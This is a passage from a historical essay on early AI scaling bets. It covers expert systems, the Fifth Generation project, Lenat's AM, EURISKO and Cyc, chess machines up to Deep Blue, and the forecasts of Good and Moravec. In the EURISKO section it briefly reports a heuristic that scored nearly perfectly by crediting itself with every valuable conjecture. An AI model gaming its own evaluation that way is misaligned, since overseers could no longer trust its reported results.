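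McCarthy's best-known example was MYCIN. He wrote that if a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would have died of dehydration. Cholera was outside MYCIN's subject, and a doctor using it would have known to replace the lost fluids. The program was therefore useful with a doctor present, but its score on meningitis cases was a poor guide to how it would do alone. A rule about cholera would fix this case, but the next unforeseen case would need another. Lenat and his colleagues proposed giving programs common sense instead.

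### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer that would work by logical deduction. Kazuhiro Fuchi led its research institute in Tokyo. The project's name counted earlier computers as four generations, from vacuum tubes to very dense chips. The new computer's basic operation would be the logical inference, one step of applying a rule to facts, such as concluding that Ann is Carl's grandmother because she is the mother of his father. Computers of the time performed perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 inferences per second. The project aimed for 100 million to a billion, using many processors in parallel.

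Bobrow and colleagues described a "high road" in expert systems, in which a program reasons from the basic principles of a subject through long chains of steps and can use the same knowledge for several purposes. They said its ultimate goal was a capability general enough to work across subjects, including common-sense reasoning. But such programs were usually too slow for large practical problems, so only researchers used them. Faster inference would have helped, so there was good reason to want it.

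By 1992 the institute had built five parallel inference machines, the largest with several hundred processors, and peak speeds had passed 100 million inferences per second, the low end of the target. It had also written an operating system, a parallel logic language and some experimental applications, including one for legal reasoning. A theorem prover from the project soon settled some open questions about finite algebras, which can be stated exactly in a few lines. But ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper, and few people outside the project had a use for the special machines. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

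The machines largely met their speed target, so the project is a fairly good test of what faster inference could do without more knowledge. Going from 100,000 inferences per second to 100 million is a 1,000-fold increase, which, as with GPS, takes a blind search only a few steps deeper. A program like XCON, where knowledge had already removed the search, produces the same answer sooner. DEC had already seen this limit. A new version of the language XCON was written in was expected to cut the average order from about 15 minutes of computing to 1.5, but a tenfold speedup could not correct a wrong rule or supply a missing one. Inference speed also had no effect on how fast people wrote rules. At XCON's rate of about 55 added rules per person-year, a knowledge base of 100,000 rules would take about 1,800 person-years on any computer.

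### Was it a bet on general intelligence?

As Muehlhauser concluded from evidence he calls mixed, people involved in the expert-systems boom mostly did not believe that scaling existing methods would produce general intelligence. A search for individuals' published predictions of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolations of computing power with little connection to expert systems. Senior researchers were also trying to lower expectations, and introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, while the field was still attracting a lot of money. According to a *Fortune* article that year, Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank said that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that real advances would need new ideas.

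The Fifth Generation project had wider aims. Its 1981 planning documents described computers that would approach human intelligence, understand speech and pictures, and serve people in every part of society. They also listed social purposes such as raising productivity and coping with an ageing population. Some targets were specific enough to check, including a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would be 90% accurate and leave the other 10% to people. Bar-Hillel had argued that the last part of translation was the hardest to automate, and the planners allowed for human help with it.

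The Fifth Generation project was the closest thing to a scaling bet in the expert-systems boom, because it set a numerical target for one input, speed, and described human-like abilities as the result. But the plan also included research on storing knowledge and understanding language, so the planners did not think speed alone would be enough, and they gave no date for a machine with the full range of human abilities. When the project ended, Fuchi said that outsiders had exaggerated its aims from the start and that it now looked like a failure by their standards. He had a point about the more excited foreign commentary, but the plan had promised nearly human intelligence.

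The companies that had bought expert systems lost interest as sales slumped and investors stopped funding new firms. According to Communications of the ACM, the same basic rule-based approach returned in the 1990s under the name of business logic, without any claim that it was intelligent.

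## Cyc and hand-written common sense, from 1984

Most expert systems covered a single speciality. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought that somebody should write down what everybody knows. He came to this idea after two of his earlier programs stopped making discoveries. In 1984 he started Cyc, named after "encyclopedia", and he worked on it until he died in 2023. Cyc is probably the clearest bet on scaling in AI before modern neural networks, because Lenat said what input was needed, estimated its cost and said when there would be enough of it.

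### AM and EURISKO

The Automated Mathematician (AM) was Lenat's doctoral project, finished in 1976. He gave it 115 simple concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics for developing them. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each one by the reasons for doing it, and always did the task with the highest score. A task could create a new concept or add more tasks to the list.

One of AM's heuristics was to try a looser version of any concept that had very few examples. Another was to examine extreme cases. For the function that lists a number's divisors, that means looking for numbers with as few divisors as possible. Only 1 has a single divisor, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It then turned to trivial arithmetic, until no task on its list scored high enough to be worth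 doing.

Lenat explained AM's stall in a 1984 paper with John Seely Brown. Each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so the number of discoveries roughly equals the number of heuristics. A program with a few hundred heuristics can therefore be expected to make a few hundred discoveries and stop. Lenat could revive AM by adding heuristics himself, but it always stalled again soon afterward.

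Lenat and Brown also thought mathematics had been a lucky choice of subject for AM. The program stored concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and a small change to a Lisp program often produces another meaningful mathematical function. The same kind of change to a heuristic usually produced nonsense. Other researchers found AM's success hard to assess because Lenat's descriptions of the heuristics were vague and he had not published the code.

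EURISKO, the next program, had a language better suited to heuristics and could invent new ones. Its best-known success was winning a 1981 tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller, in which each player designed a fleet on a fixed budget. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, while EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. EURISKO won again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. But Lenat checked the program's work every morning, deleting bad heuristics and adding good ones, and he gave himself 60% of the credit. One heuristic that EURISKO invented earned a nearly perfect score by listing itself as a discoverer of every valuable conjecture. EURISKO eventually stalled too, because the rules for inventing rules also had a limited number of good uses.

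Lenat reasoned that people don't stall in this way because they can borrow ideas from everything else they know. Lenat and colleagues gave the example of treating an infection as a war, in which bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If the program has a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy but no matching medical rule, it can propose one. They expected such analogies to become more common as the program's knowledge grew. They also admitted that it was hard to find an example that didn't look contrived, so the argument for analogy relied mostly on intuition and anecdotes about inventors.

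### The plan of 1985

Lenat ran Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas, a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The project was planned to take about ten years. Lenat and his colleagues argued that machine learning and programs that understood English had been hard to scale up because they lacked a large base of knowledge about the world, which people would have to write by hand.

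Cyc's developers started with short encyclopedia articles and recorded both what an article stated and what its author expected readers to know already. The first article, about the fuel coke, stated that coke is the hard, grey, porous material left over when people heat coal without air, and that blast furnaces use it. It did not state that half a lump of coke is still coke, that a fuel stores energy for later, or that nobody would make coke from coal unless coke was worth more to them.

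John McCarthy gave them a harder example: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader takes it for granted that Wellington was alive at the time and heard the news. To draw the same conclusions, a program needs several general facts:

- People react only to events that they know about.
- A person has to be alive to know about anything.
- News of a famous person's death spreads widely, and is especially likely to reach that person's rivals.

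The team then asked why people pass on news, which led them to chart human motives, with survival and emotional well-being near the top.

The planners based their estimate of the work on a one-volume encyclopedia, which has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. They assumed that one person could enter a paragraph a day, which comes to 150 person-years at 200 working days a year. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had nine times as many articles, and they were about five times as long, so it would have taken 6,750 person-years at the same rate.

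Lenat and his colleagues also said what would count as failure. Their first large target was to enter one example of each of about 400 kinds of article. They wrote that if this was not within reach after a few years, it would be time to rethink the entire project. A second test was how many new common-sense concepts each new article required. In late 1985 it was dozens, and they guessed that after the first few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new concept for every ten articles. If it stayed high, they would need some other way to keep the knowledge base from "continuing to explode in size".

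This was far more careful than Dostert's 1954 guess that a hundred rules would be enough for translation. The curve would have shown whether common sense is finite in practice, which was the main doubt about the project, but not whether a program with all that knowledge could use it as flexibly as a person does. Lenat (1995), reviewing the project in Communications of the ACM, did not report what the rate had become.

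### How Cyc represents knowledge and reasons

The first version of Cyc stored knowledge in frames, which are records with labelled slots, such as "colour: grey". Frames could not easily express facts that relate three things, such as Austin lying between Dallas and San Antonio, or facts about what somebody believes. Around 1990 the team moved to a formal logic that could express such facts, and re-entered much of the knowledge. Each entry is an assertion, and two examples from 1995 are that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter while half a table is not a table.

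Almost every such assertion has exceptions, and Cyc has two ways of handling them:

1. Contexts. Every assertion belongs to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. An ordinary context assumes that there is enough light, and in that context people can see each other's noses. In a context of total darkness, people can see nothing. The two assertions don't clash, because a program that moves one into another context must bring its assumptions along.
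2. Defaults. Cyc treats most assertions as true unless there is a better argument against them. From "birds fly" and "Pingu is a bird", it would conclude that Pingu flies. If it then received the assertions that Pingu is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, it would compare the arguments and prefer the more specific one.

Lenat at first gave each assertion in Cyc a numerical certainty, as MYCIN did. But people cannot say whether a certainty should be 0.99 or 0.9998, and expert-system builders had begun adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would rank just above another. With dozens of people writing hundreds of thousands of rules, this became unmanageable. Cyc instead records comparisons, for example that people see hearts less often than noses.

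Using this knowledge quickly was harder than storing it. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, recalls that Lenat at first seemed to regard the search for correct inferences as the main problem. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat credited philosophers of a century ago with solving the theoretical half, since formal logic gives a mechanical procedure for drawing every conclusion that follows from a set of facts. The other half is doing it fast enough, because a general procedure may try to combine any assertion with any other, which leads to a combinatorial explosion.

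Cyc's developers responded by adding special routines for common kinds of inference. To show that a poodle is an animal, for instance, a routine can follow only the "is a kind of" links in the knowledge base, from poodle to dog to mammal to animal. Routines post their results in a shared workspace, where other routines can use them. Lenat counted two such routines in 1986, about 20 in 1990 and more than 1,100 by 2022. By 2010 the team had switched off the most general one, because Cyc ran faster without it. As a result, Cyc is incomplete, meaning that it will never reach some conclusions that follow from its assertions.

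Those 1,100 routines complicate the scaling bet. In a 1991 paper, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had proposed that knowledge is all there is to intelligence, and that "no sophisticated, as-yet-unknown control structure is required". Cyc's builders could fairly say that each routine was ordinary engineering, but skilled people had to keep inventing its reasoning methods, and the 1985 estimate of one paragraph per person per day did not allow for that work.

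### The turning point

Lenat planned to write only some of Cyc's knowledge by hand. He compared this to priming a pump, where pouring in a little water lets the pump draw up the rest. He expected that once Cyc had enough common sense, it would understand ordinary text, learn from it with less and less help, and eventually run experiments to find out what nobody had written. In 1985 reading was only one option for the later stages, but by about 1990 it had become the goal, with a target date.

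Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, collected forecasts and size estimates from Lenat's papers, talks and press interviews. Together with the 1985 and 1995 papers, they show how the date moved:

| Year | Assertions at the time | What Lenat or the project expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | Only just begun | Most of a desk encyclopedia entered in about ten years |
| 1990 | About 1 million, before the team re-entered the knowledge | Cyc ready to learn by reading by 1995 |
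| 1991 | Not given | Break-even at about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995 |
| 1995 | About 1 million | Transition approaching, with very high hopes for the next ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007, and all recorded human knowledge by about 2011 |
| 2015 | 15 million | Pump 95% primed |

In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc. By then the remaining work was mostly adding knowledge of particular fields for customers. Cyc was still not learning by itself from ordinary text.

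The 1991 forecast that 10 million facts would be enough is the easiest to test. In 1995 Cyc had about a tenth of that number. It passed 10 million between 2001 and 2015, and by Liu's count it eventually reached about 30 million. If about 10 million had been enough, people should have noticed a change well before Cyc reached 30 million.

A believer could argue that the threshold was simply higher, and the project's own estimates varied enough to allow for that. Lenat recalled in 1995 that the plan had been to start with a million axioms. He had those by then, but the transition to learning by reading was still ahead. According to Liu, a 1989 text put 1 million assertions at only 0.1% of common sense and said that Cyc would need 10% to 50%, or 100 million to 500 million assertions. The range from 1 million to 500 million suggests that the estimates weren't based on a settled theory of why reading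 should start to work.

The figure of 10 million has a rough derivation. Around 1990 the project compared several estimates of how many concepts an educated adult has. One multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each, and another multiplied the hours in a childhood by four new concepts an hour. All came out near a million except one, which gave about 200,000 words. Cyc had about ten assertions per concept in 1995, so a million concepts would need 10 million assertions. This estimates how much an adult knows, but it doesn't show whether a program with the same number of written facts could read like an adult.

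### What an assertion cost

Lenat reported in 1995 that a person-century of work on Cyc had produced about a million hand-written axioms. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 12 minutes per axiom. At the same rate, 10 million axioms would take 1,000 person-years. Reaching 10 million by 1995, eleven years into the project, would have required roughly ten times as many people or much less time per axiom.

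Other figures give quite different costs:

| Basis | Assertions | Person-years | Minutes per assertion | Person-years for 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenat's 1995 figures | 1 million | 100 | 12 | 1,000 |
| Press figures from 2001–2002, at $100,000 per person-year | 1.5 million | about 600 | 48 | 4,000 |
| Lenat's later estimate for one rule | Not applicable | Not applicable | 80 | about 6,700 |
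| Liu's totals | 30 million | 2,000 | 8 | about 670 |

The range is wide partly because the figures count different things. The 80 minutes includes finding out what the rule should be and testing it. The $60 million behind the second row also paid for software and work on customers' projects. A simple fact takes much less time to enter than a general rule. In one government project, lightly trained specialists could enter up to 100 facts about terrorist groups per hour, or one every 36 seconds.

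Lenat thought the number of assertions was a misleading measure of progress. Cyc contained about a thousand occupations, and stating separately for each pair that people in one are rarely in the other would take about 500,000 assertions. The single assertion that people in one occupation are rarely in another, unless one is a kind of the other, covers them all. So a good knowledge base can be smaller than a bad one that supports the same conclusions. This is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with no measure of progress, because the project did not regularly publish a better one, such as the share of unseen questions Cyc could answer.

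The most relevant measure of whether Cyc was learning to learn is how much human labour each new assertion took, which should have fallen toward zero. By Liu's estimate, the cost per assertion fell from about $5 between 1990 and 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. That is an improvement, but the estimates are hard to reconcile with Liu's totals of $200 million and 30 million assertions, which average nearly $7 per assertion. Liu also points out that the later assertions were probably easier, because many came from business rules that customers had already written down.

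### Why reading did not take over

To learn from text, Cyc had to turn English sentences into its own logic. In 1994 Lenat and R. V. Guha reported that Cyc could work out the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of USA Today, and the meaning of most of those if it already contained the proper names. In 2006 a Cycorp team described a system that searched the web for new facts and used Cyc to filter them. Reviewers judged about half of the resulting sentences correct.

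A system that is right half the time can help a person who checks its work, but it cannot safely learn on its own. If a conclusion depends on three learned assertions and half of learned assertions are wrong, the chance that all three are right is about one in eight. With 95% accuracy, it is about 86%. Errors would also affect how the program interpreted later text. By Lenat's account, people were still checking every axiom by hand in 2023, presumably for these reasons.

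The original argument for Cyc was that programs would read better if they knew more. Lenat used Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen, and another about translating "water" into Japanese, which uses different words for the cold water that goes into a kettle and the hot water that comes out. Each becomes easy for a program that has the relevant fact in a usable form. But much of the difficulty in reading comes from idioms, sarcasm and vague wording, which often have no exact counterpart in a formal language. A translator into logic has to decide what the writer meant before any stored assertion can help. Lenat also claimed in 1995 that statistics could not resolve such ambiguities, which language models have since disproved.

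### What outsiders could see

Cyc remained hard to evaluate from outside. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, visited in 1994 and watched it find pictures from written descriptions by reasoning about captions that people had translated into logic. He also brought a long list of everyday questions, and Cyc had trouble with many of those he tried. His test was small and came early in the project.

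In 2015 Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers who favour giving programs explicit knowledge, wrote that an outsider could hardly tell what Cyc had achieved. The project had published very little in its first 15 years, and no systematic evaluation since. Davis added in 2016 that most AI researchers regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure, and he thought this opinion was common even among people who worked on representing knowledge. He suggested that the team pick any task and show Cyc doing it impressively.

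In the early 2000s, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded Project Halo, one of the few open comparisons of Cyc with other systems. Three teams had a few months to encode part of a chemistry syllabus, and their systems then answered exam-style questions they had not seen. Cycorp, which Lenat had formed in 1995 to continue the work, did no better than the other two teams, though neither had a comparable store of common sense. But school chemistry is mostly exact rules, so the test may have required little of Cyc's general knowledge.

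Researchers outside Cycorp could use parts of the knowledge base, but few did. OpenCyc, a free subset, came out in 2001 and shut down in 2017. A 2010 study of ResearchCyc, a larger version for academics, found that some contexts sat 50 levels deep in the hierarchy, and that a trained specialist could easily need several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion. That is a large part of a 12-minute budget, and the choice gets harder as the number of contexts grows. DEC's maintainers had the same trouble with XCON.

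Businesses did pay for Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described Lucid, a new company selling the technology to banks and working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for medical studies. A doctor could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system was supposed to return the patients and its reasons for choosing them. Lenat later said the clinic's project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' queries were already in the system.

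If that is right, it is the best evidence that general knowledge, once written, can serve many purposes. But nobody outside the company seems to have checked the claim, and it doesn't show how well a simpler system would have done. Some former employees, writing anonymously online, suspected that customers could have got much of the benefit from ordinary specialised software, and that programmers had hand-built much of what looked like common-sense reasoning. Former employees may be unusually critical, but the company published little that would answer them.

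Cycorp's survival is also an achievement. It stayed in business without debt for decades, while almost every other expert-system company closed. Government agencies provided about half its revenue in the first ten years. In 2018 Lenat said that Cycorp was effectively the last large expert-system company. It was a useful business, but it fell far short of the prediction he and Guha had made around 1989 that by 2000 nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc on it.

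### Lenat's defence

In 1995, Lenat wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success", but had seen no alternative. He did not claim to know whether programs could manage without something like Cyc, and thought experience would settle it. He guessed that most applications would combine several technologies, including neural networks and Cyc. Elsewhere that year he was less cautious, writing that general artificial intelligence was "in sight".

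In later years, Lenat mainly defended Cyc by arguing that the alternatives looked easier only because they avoided the hard part. He argued that programs that learn patterns from data could be impressive without being able to reason through many steps or explain their conclusions, and he thought it reckless to trust them with medicine or money. In Cyc, a person can read and correct the assertions behind every step of an argument, which is a real advantage where mistakes have serious consequences. But a readable argument can still rest on a false assertion, and readability doesn't help when Cyc can't interpret the question.

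The fullest statement of this view is Lenat's last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, which he wrote with Marcus in 2023. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, such as explaining its reasoning and weighing arguments for and against a conclusion. They argued that language models, which produce plausible text without a guarantee that it is true, fell short on many of them. They proposed combining language models with systems like Cyc. Cyc could check a model's answers, reject false ones, and generate true sentences for training the model, including obvious facts that people rarely write down. The model could propose new assertions for people or Cyc to check.

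Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* also reports that Lenat hoped for such a hybrid, but adds that he argued AI cannot become intelligent. That second claim is hard to reconcile with forty years of forecasts.

The last part of the 2023 proposal reverses the 1985 plan. Lenat had expected a program with hand-written common sense to learn to read, and he had dismissed learning from scratch as a hope for a "free lunch". By 2023, he and Marcus thought the language models ChatGPT and Bard often understood English better than Cyc did, and they wanted to use them to read text for Cyc.

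## Chess machines and forecasts from computing power, 1959–1998

Adding each assertion to Cyc took a person's time, whereas chess programs improved mainly through computer speed, which got cheaper almost every year. Around 1980 an engineer measured how much playing strength increased with speed. This makes chess the early case most similar to today's scaling of AI.

In a 1983 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled that AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed whoever grasped the essence of great chess would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". The researchers expected the same principles to carry over to other work that needs intelligence. The two added, with hindsight, that many brilliant chess players are unexceptional in other ways and that plenty of brilliant people play mediocre chess.

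In 1957 Simon forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. By the late 1960s programs could beat club players, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a lecture by a computer scientist who is also an international master. In 1968 another international master, David Levy, bet McCarthy and others that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. He won the bet but lost one game to the program Chess 4.7, the first game any master had lost to a computer.

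### How a chess program searches

Simon and Newell hoped to get strong play from rules of thumb like those people use. The method that eventually won relies much more on counting:

1. From the current position, the program generates every legal move, every reply to each of those, and so on to a fixed depth. A single move by one side is called a ply.
2. It gives each final position a score, mostly by adding up the value of the pieces, with adjustments for things such as the safety of the king.
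3. It works backward from these scores. On its own turns it takes the move that leads to the highest score, and on the opponent's turns it assumes the reply that leads to the lowest.

A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight plies ahead means scoring 35^8 positions, or about 2.3 trillion. At 160,000 positions per second, one move would take more than five months.

Alpha-beta pruning removes most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that move A keeps the game level, and then finds that one reply to move B wins its queen. The opponent can always choose that reply, so B is worse than A whatever the other replies lead to, and the program can skip them. If the program always examines the best move first, it needs only about 3 million positions to search eight plies, which takes 19 seconds. This is equivalent to considering about six moves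 at each ply instead of 35. Real programs don't order moves perfectly, but good ones get fairly close.

Chess programs still face a combinatorial explosion, since each extra ply multiplies the work by about six. But unlike a program looking for a proof, which has no result until the proof is complete, a chess program benefits from searching deeper even if it doesn't reach the end of the game. One that searches seven plies usually plays better than one that searches six.

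### Belle and the price of a rating point

Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, and Joe Condon built a chess machine called Belle at Bell Labs in 1977. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, by 1980 it had special circuits for generating moves and scoring positions, which let it examine 160,000 positions per second, and it cost $17,000. The first Belle searched four plies, and the one that won the North American computer championship in 1978 searched eight, by the account in IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine*. In 1983 it earned the title of master. (The Buffalo lecture, *Chess and Informatics*, says that Cray Blitz, a program for a supercomputer, had reached a master's rating two years before.)

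Thompson used Belle to measure how much searching deeper improved play. He made copies that differed only in how many plies they searched and had them play each other in matches of twenty games. In the first experiment, each copy played the one that searched a ply deeper. In the second, copies that searched from four to nine plies all played one another. Accounts date this work to either the late 1970s or 1982, the year the computer-chess researcher Ernst Heinz gave in a newsgroup exchange (Arsenault and Heinz, 1999).

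Such results can be converted into differences in chess rating. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should on average score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, which is 64% for a lead of 100 rating points and 91% for a lead of 400. The three-ply copy scored 4 out of 20 against the four-ply copy, so the extra ply was worth about 240 rating points. The four-ply copy scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply copy, so the next ply was worth about 170. Each match had only twenty games, so luck could easily shift either figure by 100 points.

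Monty Newborn, another computer-chess researcher, had suggested that doubling a program's speed would gain it 100 points. If each additional ply takes 5.5 times as much work, searching one ply deeper requires about two and a half doublings and should gain about 250 points. Thompson found that this held from about four to six plies, and that deeper searches gained less than predicted.

Thompson's result was an early scaling law. Dostert and Feigenbaum had no comparable law for adding rules. Thompson had a curve with several points on it, and its input was computing power, which anyone could buy and which was getting cheaper without any effort on his part. He later recalled extrapolating with some "fake-y back of the envelope calculations", which suggested that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. His matches probably overstated the gain against people, because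 the copies shared all their other faults and one that searched a ply deeper could exploit exactly what the other missed.

### From Belle to Deep Blue

The chess machine Deep Blue began as a student project at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. Feng-hsiung Hsu put the most time-critical routine, move generation, on its own chip, and the resulting machine, then called ChipTest, could examine 50,000 positions per second. The magazine article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* argued that from then on its makers went to extraordinary lengths to exploit speed. IBM hired the team, and by 1997 Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second on 32 processors, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. In May 1997 it beat world champion Garry Kasparov over six games, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

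Thompson's figures allow a rough check of how much of this speed alone should have bought:

1. Deep Blue was 1,250 times faster than Belle, which is about 10.3 doublings.
2. Thompson thought Belle's rating was probably about 2,300. At 100 points per doubling, a Belle with Deep Blue's speed should have reached about 3,330.
3. Kasparov's rating was about 2,800. Deep Blue scored 3.5 points out of 6 against him, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 points and a rating of about 2,860.
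4. The actual gain was therefore about 560 points, or 54 per doubling.

Six games are a small sample, so the result could be off by 100 points or more, but only a much larger error would make it consistent with the early rate. Playing strength kept rising with speed for ten more doublings, up to the world championship, but each doubling added only about half as many points as the first few plies had suggested. Thompson himself had noticed that the gains were shrinking. His guess about the title was much more accurate than the straight-line extrapolation, since 10.3 doublings add about four plies to Belle's eight, for a total of 12.

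Even 54 points per doubling overstates the effect of speed. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) mentions Deep Blue's database of openings and endings, and the scoring functions its builders had tuned with the help of grandmasters. Those must have accounted for some of the 560 points.

Later programs also gained less from each doubling of search as they examined more positions. In an experiment with Houdini 3, a program from 2013, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added about 300 rating points, while going from 2 million to 4 million added 79.

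Moravec estimated that the number of move sequences chess machines could explore grew ten-million-fold in forty years. At that rate, which means doubling about every 20 months, the number would have grown less than 60-fold in the ten years Simon allowed. Simon's forecast therefore needed better methods to provide most of the improvement, and the heuristics he was counting on did not provide it. This is part of why the computer scientist Richard Sutton later used chess as an example of raw computation outperforming built-in human knowledge.

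### Why the curve was only about chess

The curve that led to Deep Blue did not support IBM's description of the match as heralding a future in which computers could simulate human thinking. The curve related positions searched per second to chess ratings, and both depended on features of chess. The rules define every legal move, the result of a move is certain, and counting pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Running a shop has none of these features, so there would be nothing for a faster program to search.

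Go is a cleaner comparison because it is also a board game with exact rules. It has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and nobody had found a simple way to score an unfinished game. In 1997, when a chess machine beat the world champion, the best Go programs still lost to ordinary amateurs. If strength at chess had measured progress toward general ability, some of that progress should have shown up in Go.

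The old belief that chess held the core of human thought was conditional on finding the essence of great play and the principles that all intelligent behaviour shares. Deep Blue's builders won without them, and by Moravec's account they claimed no intelligence for their machine. So the match didn't really test the belief, but it did show that a benchmark can lose its meaning when someone reaches it by a method that nobody had in mind when choosing it.

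### Good's lizard

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former wartime codebreaker, made forecasts that didn't depend on any demonstration. In a 1959 report he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", that is, between 1972 and 1989. He predicted that once a good enough machine existed, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow.

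In 1962 Good gave his reasons, which Muehlhauser quotes. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Good therefore thought the main problem was to give a machine the inborn abilities of a small lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts". People could then probably build a machine with the intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He guessed this would happen in 1978, at a cost of 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or between $50 million and $5 billion.

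Good's argument is a pure scaling bet, with money as the input, only once a machine matches a lizard. He didn't claim that anybody knew how to build that machine, and he had no curve to extrapolate. Evolution's timetable is also weak evidence about cost. A million years may have been enough for the last step because evolution was mostly enlarging what already existed, as Good's argument requires, or because the earlier steps had produced unusually good material to work on. In the second case, a machine that matched a lizard might have the wrong design for growing into anything else.

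Good's choice of a lizard has held up better than his dates. Others treated draughts and chess as the highest goal, but Good saw that a lizard, which can play neither, has already solved most of the problem. Machines could beat strong draughts players by the early 1960s, though they had nothing like a lizard's ability to find its way around and catch insects.

In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. Unlike Simon, he said how unsure he was, but nobody built such a machine in either period.

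### Moravec's estimates of the brain

Hans Moravec was a student of McCarthy's at Stanford in the 1970s, and he was trying to get a computer to see. The work convinced him that the machines were hopelessly slow. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, tried to say by how much:

1. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images per second.
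2. The part of the brain that processes vision is about 1,000 times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that performs one simple operation, such as sharpening an edge. So it performs about 10 billion such operations on single points per second.
3. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one simple operation on a picture of a million points.
4. The brain's visual system is therefore about 1.6 million times faster.

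A second estimate, from the number of nerve cells and how often they can switch, also gave a factor of about a million. Moravec thought that a million small processors would be enough, and that in ten years a million dollars would buy their equivalent. His price forecast assumed a 1,000-fold fall in ten years, though his own chart showed 100-fold. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," comparing the situation with early aviation, where engineers learned to refine wings only after they had engines strong enough to get a clumsy aeroplane off the ground.

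He said most AI problems already had brute-force solutions that were too slow to run. Moravec (1977), in *INTELLIGENT MACHINES*, repeated the argument and thought human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". He listed several signs of progress, including a chess program that had just won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as earlier chess machines.

McCarthy answered in the same month as the first essay, in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would be adequate even with a billion times the computing power, 1,000 times more than Moravec asked for. He thought that existing computers, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence. He called Moravec's claim about brute-force solutions "simply false". McCarthy argued that, by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10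 could do everything the visual system does to one picture in 160,000 seconds. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if Moravec knew the solution, he could demonstrate it on a single picture.

That is about 44 hours, and the argument seems decisive for a finished program but less so for one that has to be found by trial and error, which was the stronger part of Moravec's case. A thousand attempts at 44 hours each would take five years of nonstop computing, while a machine 1,000 times faster would finish them in two days. Extra speed can't replace a missing idea, but it can make it much faster to find out which ideas work. McCarthy partly admitted this when he wrote that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase. Moravec later conceded in *Ripples and Puddles* that the view that hardware was already sufficient could seem plausible for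 reasoning, but he called it "preposterous for sensing".

### Moving dates

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how his own expectations changed. With the figures from his essays, they look like this:

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine he had in mind | Expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
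| 1976 | About 1 trillion | Linked processors for $1 million | About 1986 |
| End of the 1970s | Not given | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s |

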